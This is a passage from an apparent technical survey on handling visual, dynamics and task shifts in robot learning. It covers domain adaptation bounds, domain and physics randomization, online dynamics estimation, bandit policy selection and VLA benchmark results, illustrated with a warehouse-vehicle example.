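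Image translation mainly addresses how the scene looks. Bousmalis and colleagues say the methods they build on assume that the domains differ in low-level properties such as noise, resolution, lighting and colour, but not in geometry. Stein and Roy matched their simulated camera to the real one by hand. If someone later bumps the real camera out of position, more realistic textures in the training images won't correct for the new viewing angle.

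### Why matched features can still give wrong answers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that explains both the appeal of matching features and its main weakness. Let *h* be a classifier from a set H of possible classifiers, with error rate ε_S(h) in the source domain and ε_T(h) in the target domain. Then, leaving out the terms for limited sample size,

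ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*.

The distance d(S, T) comes from comparing pairs of classifiers in H. For each pair, take how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. The distance is twice the largest difference between these rates. The last term, λ*, is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H can achieve. (It has nothing to do with the weight λ in adversarial training.)

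To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with that lowest total error. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement. That rate exceeds the source-domain rate by at most ½ d(S, T). In the source domain, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

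Ordinary training reduces ε_S(h), and adversarial training aims to reduce d(S, T). But nobody can measure λ* without target labels, so Ben-David and colleagues have to assume that some classifier does well in both domains. A related bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) has a separate term for the difference between the two labelling rules, which also can't be measured without target labels.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle must classify each image patch as obstacle or floor. By day, ceiling lamps make the floor look bright and the obstacles dark. At night, only the vehicle's headlight is on, so the obstacles look bright and the floor dark. Half of the patches show obstacles in both conditions. If an encoder keeps only the brightness of each patch, its features are half bright and half dark both by day and at night, so the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling the two conditions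 apart. Yet the rule "dark means obstacle", which is always right by day, misclassifies every patch at night.

Here ε_S(h) and d(S, T) are both zero, but λ* is 1 because any rule based on brightness is right in one domain exactly when it is wrong in the other. A single classifier could be right in both domains if the encoder kept track of whether the headlight was on, but adversarial training removes this information because it reveals the domain. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a counterexample of this kind, showing that matched features and a low source error don't guarantee a low target error.

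Matching features also causes errors under label shift. Suppose people appear in 1% of the source images and 10% of the target images. If a detector makes no errors on the source images and its features match perfectly across the two domains, it reports a person in 1% of the images in each domain, so it must be wrong on at least 9% of the target images. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound on the combined error in the two domains. When the label frequencies differ, this bound rises as the features match more closely. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that if the domains don't overlap at all, adaptation is impossible without further assumptions.

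The method is still useful, as the sunny images show, but a low domain error is no evidence of safe behaviour. A team needs at least a few labelled target images to check the result. Stein and Roy used some labelled target images to tune their collision predictor, so even their method wasn't entirely free of labels. In 2021, Koh and colleagues tried existing methods for distribution shift on their ten datasets and still found a gap between performance in familiar and new conditions.

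### Training across many appearances

Domain randomization needs no data from the new building. A designer chooses which settings ξ of the simulator to vary, such as wall textures, lamp positions and camera angle, and a probability distribution p(ξ) over them. If J(π, ξ) is the return that policy π can expect under settings ξ, training looks for the policy that maximises the average

E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of [ J(π, ξ) ].

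The simulator randomly picks new settings for each episode, and the policy trains as usual. A policy that relies on grey walls does badly when the walls turn purple, so training favours cues that work under all the settings.

The visual form of this idea dates from 2016 and 2017. Sadeghi and Levine trained a flying robot using only simulated images. Tobin and colleagues applied randomization to locating objects for a robot arm. Bousmalis and colleagues note that early grasping research varied the textures, lighting and camera position but used simple scenes of cubes and other basic shapes. The same objective also covers randomized physics, which addresses dynamics shift.

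Like the person detector's average error, this objective can hide poor performance in rare settings. If 10% of the simulated episodes are dark, a policy that succeeds in 95% of bright episodes and 20% of dark ones averages 87.5%, which beats a policy that succeeds in 85% of both. A company that plans to run its vehicles at night would prefer the second policy. It could train for one like it by simulating more dark episodes or by optimising for the worst case, but both require knowing that darkness matters.

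Randomization can also remove useful information. Stein and Roy object that it suits only tasks that don't depend on texture and lighting. For example, a vehicle that has learned to ignore all floor textures can't use texture to recognise a wet patch. In the grasping experiments, visual randomization without any real data raised success from 23.5% to 36.0%, well short of GraspGAN's 63.4%. When the training data also included a tenth of the labelled real samples, randomization helped slightly with one set of simulated objects and hurt slightly with another. GraspGAN used millions of real images, so this comparison mostly shows how much such images help when a team can get them.

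### One method, opposite results for colour and camera

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, compared eight reinforcement-learning methods on several kinds of visual change. Each policy trained in one fixed scene and then faced altered scenes without further training. Wibowo and colleagues later reanalysed the results by calculating how much of its training performance each method lost:

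| Method | Robot hand, hard colour change | Robot hand, hard camera change | Driving, easy weather | Driving, hard weather | Driving, new road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 30% | 81% | 37% | 76% | 87% |
| SGQN | 64% | 43% | 27% | 87% | 82% |
| SRM | 45% | 81% | 3% | 51% | 86% |
| SVEA | 55% | 81% | 8% gain | 76% | 96% |

These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to read the training performance off published graphs with a digitizing tool, averaging the last tenth of each curve.

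The robot-hand tasks, from a set called Adroit, include opening a door and using a hammer. PIE-G, whose encoder was trained beforehand on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the most robust to new colours. SGQN, which learns which pixels matter for the decision, lost about twice as much performance as PIE-G under new colours but only about half as much when the camera was moved. Yuan and colleagues attribute SGQN's smaller loss under a moved camera to its better representation of the shapes and relative positions of objects. Which of the two methods ranks higher therefore depends on whether the test changes the colours or the camera position.

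Good performance in the training scene also did not predict good performance after a visual change. The method VRL3 had the highest success rate in the training scene, about 90%, but failed every attempt after even the easy colour change.

The driving results come from the simulator CARLA, where "weather" includes rain, road wetness and light. SRM, which randomly alters the coarse and fine detail of its training images, performed best in hard weather among the methods in the table. Yuan and colleagues suspect that PIE-G did worse in the dark because ImageNet photographs contain mostly fine detail, which dark scenes lack. All four methods lost more than 80% on the new road layouts, which are a task shift. That test also took place in heavy rain at sunset, so the layouts can't account for the whole loss.

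Relative losses can also make a weak policy look robust. A method called DrQ lost 40% of its return in hard weather and 58% on new roads, the smallest losses of any method. But its return was already low before these changes, and in hard weather it scored 23, compared with 45 for SRM.

### What large pretrained models have replaced

Pretraining already mattered for the older methods. Wulfmeier and colleagues reached 82.0% on sunny images with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, but only 52.7% without that pretraining. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) rely on pretraining much more. A VLA is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually builds on a model trained on large collections of images, text or robot recordings. Engineers then fine-tune the VLA by continuing its training on demonstrations of their own task. In these systems,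 a general pretrained encoder has largely replaced one trained to match a particular source and target domain.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on 10,030 variants of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each variant changes one of seven factors. The lighting variants change the colour, direction and highlights of the light, or switch shadows on or off. The camera variants move a fixed camera up to twice as far away, shift it around the scene, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,599 camera variants and 1,142 lighting variants. Under the official protocol, a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

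The table shows success rates for some of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, with a different fine-tuning method.

| Model | Standard scenes | New light | New background | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 56.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 10.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 13.8% |
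| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 65.1% |

The better models need little or no special adaptation to handle new backgrounds. Pretraining can't fully explain this, because OpenVLA is also a large pretrained model, and a change in lighting was enough to make it fail nine times out of ten. The models also differ in design, fine-tuning and cameras, so the table doesn't show how much pretraining contributes.

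The wrist camera makes a large difference. It moves with the robot's hand and sees objects up close, where a change of light matters less. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame, three of the models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The camera variants also move only the fixed camera, so a robot with a wrist camera still has one unchanged view. A warehouse vehicle with a single front camera is more like the version without a wrist camera, which succeeded in about one attempt in ten.

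Domain randomization is still used, now as a source of varied data for fine-tuning. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under varied conditions and used them to continue training a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while its success rate under new lighting rose only from 92.7% to 94.9%. This is strong evidence that training on varied viewpoints helps, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle kinds of change absent from the training data, because the test included only kinds that the data covered.

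Results from 2026 show the same difference between changes in lighting and changes in viewpoint. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which expresses its movements relative to its current observation instead of in fixed room coordinates, succeeded in 98.3% of the lighting variants and 69.7% of the camera variants. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) had the best overall score in its comparison, 87.8%, but scored only 60.9% with a moved camera. The best competing policy scored 75.8% on those variants.

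These figures mostly come from tests that changed one thing at a time, but a new building may have both different lamps and a different camera mount. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of standard scenes, 80% under new light and 60% with a moved camera. If the two changes acted independently, the new light would cut success by the same proportion with either camera position, and success under both changes would be 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 53%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials each, and found that success was consistently lower than independence would predict.

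## Changes in how the world responds to actions

In a dynamics shift, the same action in the same state has different results than before, so p_pre(s′ | s, a) ≠ p_post(s′ | s, a) for some state and action that occur in use. Worn brakes, a heavier load or a slippery floor can cause one. These changes may leave the camera image unchanged, so making unfamiliar images look familiar doesn't help.

### Stopping distance on a slippery floor

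Suppose the warehouse vehicle brakes so hard that its wheels lock. Friction then does all the work of stopping it. Over a distance d, this work is μmgd, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the vehicle's mass and g = 9.81 m/s². It has to equal the kinetic energy ½mv², so

d = v² / (2μg).

At 2 m/s, the vehicle needs 0.34 m to stop when the friction coefficient μ is 0.6 and 1.02 m when μ is 0.2. If it learned on the higher-friction floor to start braking half a metre before a rack, it will hit the rack at about 1.4 m/s on the lower-friction floor. A puddle might be visible in the image because it reflects the lamps, but a thin film of oil or dust may leave the image unchanged.

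The same drop in friction increases stopping distance more when friction is already low. A drop in the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 7 cm, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 adds a metre.

The mass cancels out of this formula, so a load doesn't change the stopping distance while the wheels slide. If the brakes are too weak to make the wheels slide and apply a constant force F, the distance is mv²/(2F), and doubling the total mass doubles the distance. A stop of 1.02 m can therefore come from a slippery floor, worn brakes or a heavy load. The vehicle can decide where to start braking from the distance alone, but a mechanic needs to know the cause.

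### A changed floor or a wrong model

Many robots plan with a learned model q(s′ | s, a), which estimates the true probabilities p(s′ | s, a). If the model predicts that a vehicle will stop in 0.34 m and it takes 1.02 m, the floor may have changed, or the model may have been wrong from the start, for instance because nobody braked hard while recording the training data. Wibowo and colleagues warn that such model bias doesn't necessarily mean the environment has changed.

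They cite a formula from offline reinforcement learning that compares how probable a whole trajectory is under the model and in the real environment. If both use the same policy and starting states, the ratio is the product over all steps of

q(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a).

This ratio measures disagreement but does not show which side changed. Because it is a product, small errors also compound. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at every step grows to 2.7 over 100 steps.

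To tell whether the world has changed or the model is wrong, engineers can repeat a braking command from the training recording at the same speed and with the same load. If the vehicle takes longer to stop than it did in the recording, the world has changed. If it stops as it did before and only the prediction is off, the model is wrong. More data from the old conditions could correct a wrong model, but it would not show how the vehicle brakes on a changed floor.

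When a policy is trained in simulation, any difference between the simulated and real physics is a dynamics shift between training and use, even if nothing in the warehouse has changed. Most of the evidence from physical robots concerns this gap.

### Training across many physical settings

Physics randomization uses the same objective as visual randomization, but varies masses, friction and delays instead of textures and lighting. The engineer needs a simulator, a list of the quantities that might differ between simulation and reality, and a range for each.

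Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained policies in simulation to make a robot arm push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, most of them redrawn for each simulated episode. Each link of the arm weighed between a quarter and four times its normal mass, and the damping of each joint varied by a factor of 100. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

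| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last eight steps as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The first two rows differ only in randomization, so they are the fairest test of its effect. Memory seems to help further, but with so few trials, the gap between 67% and 89% could be chance.

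Peng and colleagues also held some parameters fixed during training. Fixing the puck's friction reduced success on the real robot to 48% over 27 trials. Fixing the time between actions, which removes the simulated controller delays, reduced it to 29% over 17 trials. An engineer who randomized only obvious physical quantities such as mass and friction would have missed these delays.

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) chose much narrower ranges for a four-legged robot. They took the robot apart, weighed its pieces and measured its delays, then added small safety margins. They varied mass by 20% either way and inertia, which they had estimated rather than measured, by 50%. They trained 100 controllers for each configuration and ran the best three on the robot three times each. In the best configuration, the robot travelled more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

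They kept the ranges narrow because randomization makes a policy cautious. Across their simulated test conditions, randomized controllers had a lower average return than the others, but their return varied less. A controller trained for one exact inertia had a better best-case result than a randomized one, but did much worse when the actual inertia was different. The warehouse vehicle faces the same trade-off. A single policy without memory that has to be safe for every μ from 0.2 to 0.6 must start braking at least 1.02 m before a rack, even on a dry floor, where 0.34 m would be enough.

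OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the choice of ranges. Its algorithm starts with a single simulated hand, calibrated to the real one, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the top or bottom of its current range. Draw the others from within their ranges.
2. Run the policy and record its score.
3. Once there are enough scores for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

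OpenAI tested this on a robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 successes over ten real trials. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3, and a much longer and larger training run reached 32.0. In simulation, the policy trained with hand-picked ranges did slightly better than the one trained for the same time with automatic ranges, averaging 42.5 successes against 40.5. The longest-trained policy for the Rubik's cube completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials.

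The same experiments show how quickly hand-picked ranges can go out of date. An earlier policy had averaged 18.8 successes on the block task, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers reran it on their current setup. They presume that changes to the setup since the earlier tests caused the drop.

Setting ranges automatically still requires judgement, because the algorithm widens a range as long as the policy performs well, without any information about which values occur in the real world. It also can't vary a quantity that the simulator leaves out.

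Current systems randomize over very wide ranges and often widen them during training. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) varied ground friction from 0.05 to 2.0, motor strength from 50% to 150%, and the trunk mass of a 15.7 kg robot from 3 kg below normal to 7 kg above. It expanded these ranges as the policy improved, but used randomization only as a first stage, followed by a method that estimates the actual conditions.

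### Preparing for the worst model in a set

Robust optimization replaces the average over simulated conditions with the worst case. The engineer specifies a set U of possible dynamics, and training looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ],

where J(π, P) is the return that policy π can expect under dynamics P. A robot that looks one step ahead can use a robust version of the earlier value equation:

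V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The one-step version lets friction differ at every step, so it is at least as pessimistic as assuming one unknown friction for the whole trip.

This approach needs no probabilities, which matters for rare dangers. Suppose fast driving saves the vehicle 11 seconds per trip but causes a collision whenever the floor is wet. With the rewards from the first warehouse example, a collision reduces the total reward by 1,100 points, which is the penalty of 1,000 plus the 100 the vehicle would have earned for arriving. Each second reduces it by one point. If we ignore the discount, fast driving scores better under the average objective as long as fewer than about 1% of simulated trips have a wet floor. Under the robust objective, it scores worse if U contains any wet floor.

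But the result depends heavily on how far U extends. Suppose the vehicle comes round a corner and can see only one metre ahead. Its highest safe speed is √(2μg × 1 m), or 3.4 m/s on the dry floor. If U includes a friction of 0.2, the vehicle has to slow to 2.0 m/s on every floor, and if U includes 0.1, to 1.4 m/s. Widening U can therefore more than halve the vehicle's speed on the dry floor, but the guarantee doesn't hold on a floor whose friction is outside U. Sinha and colleagues observe that it is often unclear how large such a set should be, and leave the question to roboticists who work on applications.

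Searching for the worst dynamics also takes a lot of computation for complex robots. Peng and colleagues mention earlier methods that approximate the search with adversarial training, in which a second learner is trained to make the policy fail. Tan and colleagues tried a simpler, related method, pushing the simulated robot in random directions with a force of 130 to 220 newtons every 1.2 seconds. Errors in physical parameters can act like extra forces, so a robot that withstands pushes might also withstand those errors.

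Controllers trained with pushes to the simulated robot still did badly on the real one when the simulator lacked realistic motors and delays. Those trained with the same pushes in an improved simulator performed about as well in reality as in simulation. The pushes apparently didn't reproduce the effect of a late sensor reading, so more or stronger pushes couldn't make up for the missing delay.

### Estimating the dynamics while moving

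A robot can be less cautious if it finds out which floor it is on. After a braking command, the speed falls quickly on a dry floor and slowly on a slippery one, so the recent history of commands and movements contains information about the dynamics. The recurrent policies in the pushing and Rubik's cube experiments seem to learn to use this information by themselves. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy for the robot hand took about 1.6 seconds longer for its first flip of the cube than for later ones. When OpenAI's researchers erased its memory mid-trial, it slowed down again and then recovered.

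Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, made this estimation an explicit part of training. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and its training for a 12 kg four-legged robot has two phases, both in simulation:

1. An encoder receives 17 true values from the simulator, including the payload, the strength of each motor and the friction. It compresses them into eight numbers, *z*. A base policy receives *z* with the robot's current state and previous action, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
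2. An adaptation module receives only the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and produces an estimate ẑ. Supervised training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖². During this phase the robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the data also include stumbles.

The weights stay fixed after training. On the real robot, the module updates ẑ about ten times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

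If worn brakes and a slippery floor called for exactly the same response, they could share the same *z*, so the eight numbers don't have to identify the cause of a change. In simulated tests, the policy using this compressed estimate had a success rate of 73.5%, compared with 56.5% for a version that estimated the physical values directly, 62.4% for ordinary randomization, and 76.2% for a policy that received the true *z*. Each figure averages three training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

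Kumar and colleagues generally ran five real-world trials per method in their indoor comparisons. The robot stepped down from 15 cm in 80% of attempts. With its feet covered in plastic, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. With the adaptation module switched off, it could still walk on a wooden floor, but it mostly stood still under loads above 8 kg.

Later versions differ mainly in what they estimate and how far back they look. Li and colleagues went back to physical quantities, namely the trunk's mass and each joint's limits, which engineers can inspect. Their module needs 0.4 seconds of history. They ran ten real trials for each condition:

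| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg payload | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg payload | 0% | 50% |

The gains are large, but the robot still failed half the time with 5 kg on its back, a load well inside its training range. The comparison also favours adaptation, because the policy without adaptation received a false description of the robot as undamaged and unloaded. A policy trained to work without any description might have done better.

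*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the history to as much as 18 seconds and let it continue after a fall, so the next attempt can benefit from the last one. It trained a single policy on randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. In simulation, the policy covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal on ten robot models it had never encountered, and 98% after five seconds of practice. A real four-legged robot with a locked knee also walked on its other three legs, though training hadn't included locked knees.

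Other successors use history-based policies on different robots or add a training task. *DexFormer* (2026) uses one history-based policy for many shapes of robot hand, without a separate adaptation module. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) trains a humanoid's history encoder to predict what will happen next, so that the encoder captures more about the dynamics.

All these methods require the robot to move in ways that reveal how it responds to actions. A vehicle rolling at constant speed learns almost nothing about how well it can brake. If it first brakes hard at 2 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.2, it travels about 0.75 m, most of its stopping distance, in the first half second. By then RMA's history would contain only sliding, and the estimate might be excellent but too late to prevent a collision. The vehicle would have to brake gently now and then in open space to test the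 floor beforehand. Learning from a fall is even less suitable for a vehicle that works near people.

### Choosing among ready-made models

Bandit selection starts with a short list of candidate models or policies and tries them in use. The robot doesn't need to know which candidate is right, but at least one must be good enough, and someone has to define a score.

Paudel describes two early uses in manipulation. McConachie and Berenson (2018) gave a robot several candidate models of how rope or cloth deforms. To try a model, the robot used the model's predictions to move the gripper, then scored the model by the error remaining in the task. Laskey and colleagues (2015) treated possible grasps as the candidates when the object's shape, position and friction were uncertain. Their method found promising grasps faster than the alternatives they tested, although Paudel notes that a longer list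 of grasps might slow it down.

A standard bandit rule, UCB1, adds a bonus to the average score of each candidate *i* and chooses the one with the highest total:

average score of *i* + √(2 ln t / nᵢ).

Here *t* is the number of trips so far, nᵢ is how many of them used candidate *i*, and scores lie between 0 and 1. The bonus is large for candidates with few trips, so the rule occasionally selects them again, which helps if their early scores were low by chance.

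Suppose the vehicle has three braking policies, for dry, damp and wet floors, and the floor is wet. It tries each policy once, and they score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The rule then produces these totals:

| Trip | Dry policy | Damp policy | Wet policy | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.68 | 2.08 | 2.18 | Wet | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 2.27 | 1.93 | Damp | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 1.82 | 2.02 | Wet | 0.75 |
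| 7 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 1.84 | Dry | – |

On the seventh trip, the rule selects the dry-floor policy again, even though it has the worst average by far. Retrying a poor option is sensible for a gambler, who loses only a coin, but not for a vehicle that might hit someone. UCB1 also assumes each candidate's average score stays the same over time, which is false if the floor dries during the day.

Paudel suggests that correlations between the candidates' results could speed up the choice. Braking shows how this might work. If the vehicle measures a stopping distance of 1.02 m under the wet-floor policy, it can calculate that it would have hit the rack under the dry-floor policy, which starts braking at half a metre. One safe trip then scores all three policies, so the vehicle doesn't need to try the dangerous one again.

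If someone spills oil and μ falls to 0.05, the stopping distance at 2 m/s is about 4 m, and none of the three policies brakes early enough. The rule will still choose the best of the three. Comparing their scores can't show that all three are bad, so the vehicle also needs a minimum acceptable score.

### Dynamics outside the training range

Policies sometimes keep working outside the range of conditions they were trained on. Kumar and colleagues trained with payloads of up to 6 kg, yet their robot carried 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. Liu and colleagues doubled the amount of randomization in a simulated test, and their robots stayed upright longer when given more time to adapt. But neither result shows how far outside the training range a policy will keep working, and the methods don't provide such a limit. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover what the robot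 will encounter.

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method for handling dynamics outside the training range. They tested it on a two-legged robot, with a payload of up to 80% of the robot's weight and on an oiled surface, and report that the robot adapted competitively with conventional methods.

Dai and colleagues collected a limited batch of real data in the new conditions and used it to correct a dynamics model first trained in simulation. They then trained the policy inside the corrected model, without further trials on the robot, so the policy could recover its performance only as far as the model matched the real dynamics. To get varied data, they ran several versions of the policy, some with added noise. With data from a single policy, the model would have made plausible but wrong predictions about behaviour that policy never produced. They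 also trained several prediction heads on resampled data and used the disagreement between the heads as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, to discourage the policy from exploiting regions that the model represents badly.

This removes the need to guess the right range in advance, but the robot has to operate in the new conditions before it can handle them well. Kumar and colleagues had objected to such data collection because even three to five minutes of walking with a bad policy could damage a robot. The objection is weaker when the dynamics change slowly. If a robot's brakes wear down over several months, there is plenty of time to record test stops in an empty aisle, but there is no time to do this before the robot reaches an oil spill behind the next rack.

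## Changes in objects, layout, instructions and goals

A task shift is a change in the objects, layout, instruction or reward that defines what the robot has to do. The layout of known objects can change, as when a company moves its warehouse racks and a robotic vehicle's old route ends at a shelf. A new object can appear, such as a tall drum that tips over if the vehicle takes a corner as fast as it did with a crate. The instruction can change from "take the crate to bay 3" to "take the drum to bay 5". The company can also change the reward, for instance by penalising collisions more heavily. In all four cases, the vehicle can do the wrong thing even if its camera and brakes work perfectly. Most of the evidence comes from robot arms that move household objects, often in simulation.

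### Rewording an instruction and changing it

Some new instructions call for no new behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' examples, "pick up the carrot" becomes "pick up carrot", and the arm should move exactly as before. If a carrot and a knife both lie on the table and "carrot" becomes "knife", the arm has to go somewhere else. If "pick bottle" becomes "rotate bottle", it has to do something else with the same object. In terms of the expert policy π_E, a rewording of instruction *l* as *l′* satisfies

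π_E(a | o, l′) = π_E(a | o, l),

whereas a new noun or verb usually breaks this equality.

A policy that ignores its instructions will act the same when they are reworded, so a high score on reworded instructions can't show that the policy uses them.

Training often does little to stop a network from ignoring its instructions. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a recording contains many image-action pairs but only one instruction. Suppose that in every recording that shows a stove, the arm puts a pot on it. The image then determines the task, and the network can reach a low training error without using the instruction. If someone later asks the robot to wipe the stove, the arm will probably reach for the pot.

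Xu and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, with *v* for the image:

π(a | v, l) ∝ π_p(a | v) · L(l | v, a).

The policy's first factor covers the movements that make sense in the scene, and the second measures how well the instruction fits each of them. The part of the network that generates actions is first trained using only images, and the instruction is added afterwards. In simulated pick-and-place tests with randomized layouts, the policy succeeded with unseen objects in 84% of attempts, compared with 70% for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. When the surroundings were also new, the policy succeeded in 58% of attempts and π0.5 in 50%.

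Adding irrelevant text to an instruction doesn't change the correct action, but it can make a policy fail. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested seven VLAs on such "distractor instructions". Even with the mildest version, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2% of their normal success rate, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73%. The two that failed evidently don't ignore their instructions, but respond to the wrong part.

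### When the reward changes

A trained policy no longer receives the reward, which served only to adjust the network during training.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle can take a short route past a packing station, which takes 40 seconds and carries a 1% risk of a collision, or a detour of 60 seconds without that risk. Take the rewards from the first warehouse example, ignore discounting, and count the full 40 seconds even if there is a collision. The short route is then worth

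0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 40 = 49 points,

and the detour is worth 100 − 60 = 40. Training on these rewards favours the short route. The company then raises the penalty for a collision to 3,000. The short route is now worth only 29 points, so the detour is better. But the camera images, the instructions and the effects of each action are the same as before, so the vehicle will keep taking the short route. No monitor that relies on sensor data can detect the change.

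When the reward changes, someone who knows about the change has to retrain the policy or put the new goal into the instruction. ★-Gen has a class for adverbs such as "slowly", which change how the robot should act. Adding such an adverb to the instruction can express the new goal, but this helps only if the policy has learned what the word requires. A robot that is still learning by reinforcement does receive a reward, but someone has to update that too.

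### Whether high scores reflect memorised scenes

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as an instruction, an environment and a success criterion, where the environment includes the background, the objects and their starting positions. The standard LIBERO test changes only the objects' starting positions from training, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can score above 90% by replaying movements from its training data.

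Zhou and colleagues replaced salad dressing with alphabet soup and instructed a model to put the dressing in a basket. The model grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty space. When they replaced the instruction with a random string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

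LIBERO-PRO is a benchmark that tests policies under such changes. The table gives success rates averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. The figures for OpenVLA and π0.5 come from the benchmark's leaderboard, as reproduced in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). PatchWAM is the policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and VPP2 is the policy in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026).

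| Policy | Objects look different | Reworded instruction | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |
| PatchWAM | 81% | 97% | 9% | 5% |
| VPP2 | – | – | 42% | 48% |

OpenVLA succeeds in 97% of attempts when the instruction is reworded but in none when objects swap places, as one would expect from a policy that repeats movements from its training. VPP2, a newer policy, does much better with swapped objects but still fails more than half the time.

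The last column needs careful interpretation because the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. Unless the tester corrects this, the robot receives the old instruction and fails because it is graded on the new task. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of a new task likewise changes *G* and keeps *l*. This changes the reward, so better language understanding wouldn't help a policy pass.

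Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite a re-evaluation, posted in an online issue thread, in which π0.5's success on new tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the new instruction. The evidence that models memorise positions is stronger, because swapping the objects leaves the correct instruction unchanged.

### More varied demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations with more objects in more places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2025) found that performance with new objects and in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different objects and places in the training data. More demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping.

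Collecting such data by hand is slow, but in simulation engineers can rearrange recordings they already have. Singh and Kanjilal split each LIBERO recording into phases, such as approaching and grasping, and tied each phase to the object it acts on. Let T_o be the object's original position and orientation, T̃_o its new one, and T_e the gripper's original one. The gripper's new position and orientation is then

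T̃_e = T̃_o T_o⁻¹ T_e.

The product T_o⁻¹ T_e is the gripper's pose relative to the object, and applying T̃_o to it gives the matching gripper pose at the object's new location. A gripper that was 5 cm above a lid is still 5 cm above it after the move. Singh and Kanjilal replayed every new recording in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task. They trained on about 133,000 of these recordings, including some with other rooms, other table surfaces and reworded instructions.

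The smaller of their two policies succeeded in 59% of LIBERO-PRO attempts with swapped positions and 52% with new tasks, although it has only 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. In a separate test with the target object moved 28 cm along one side of the table, their policy succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%.

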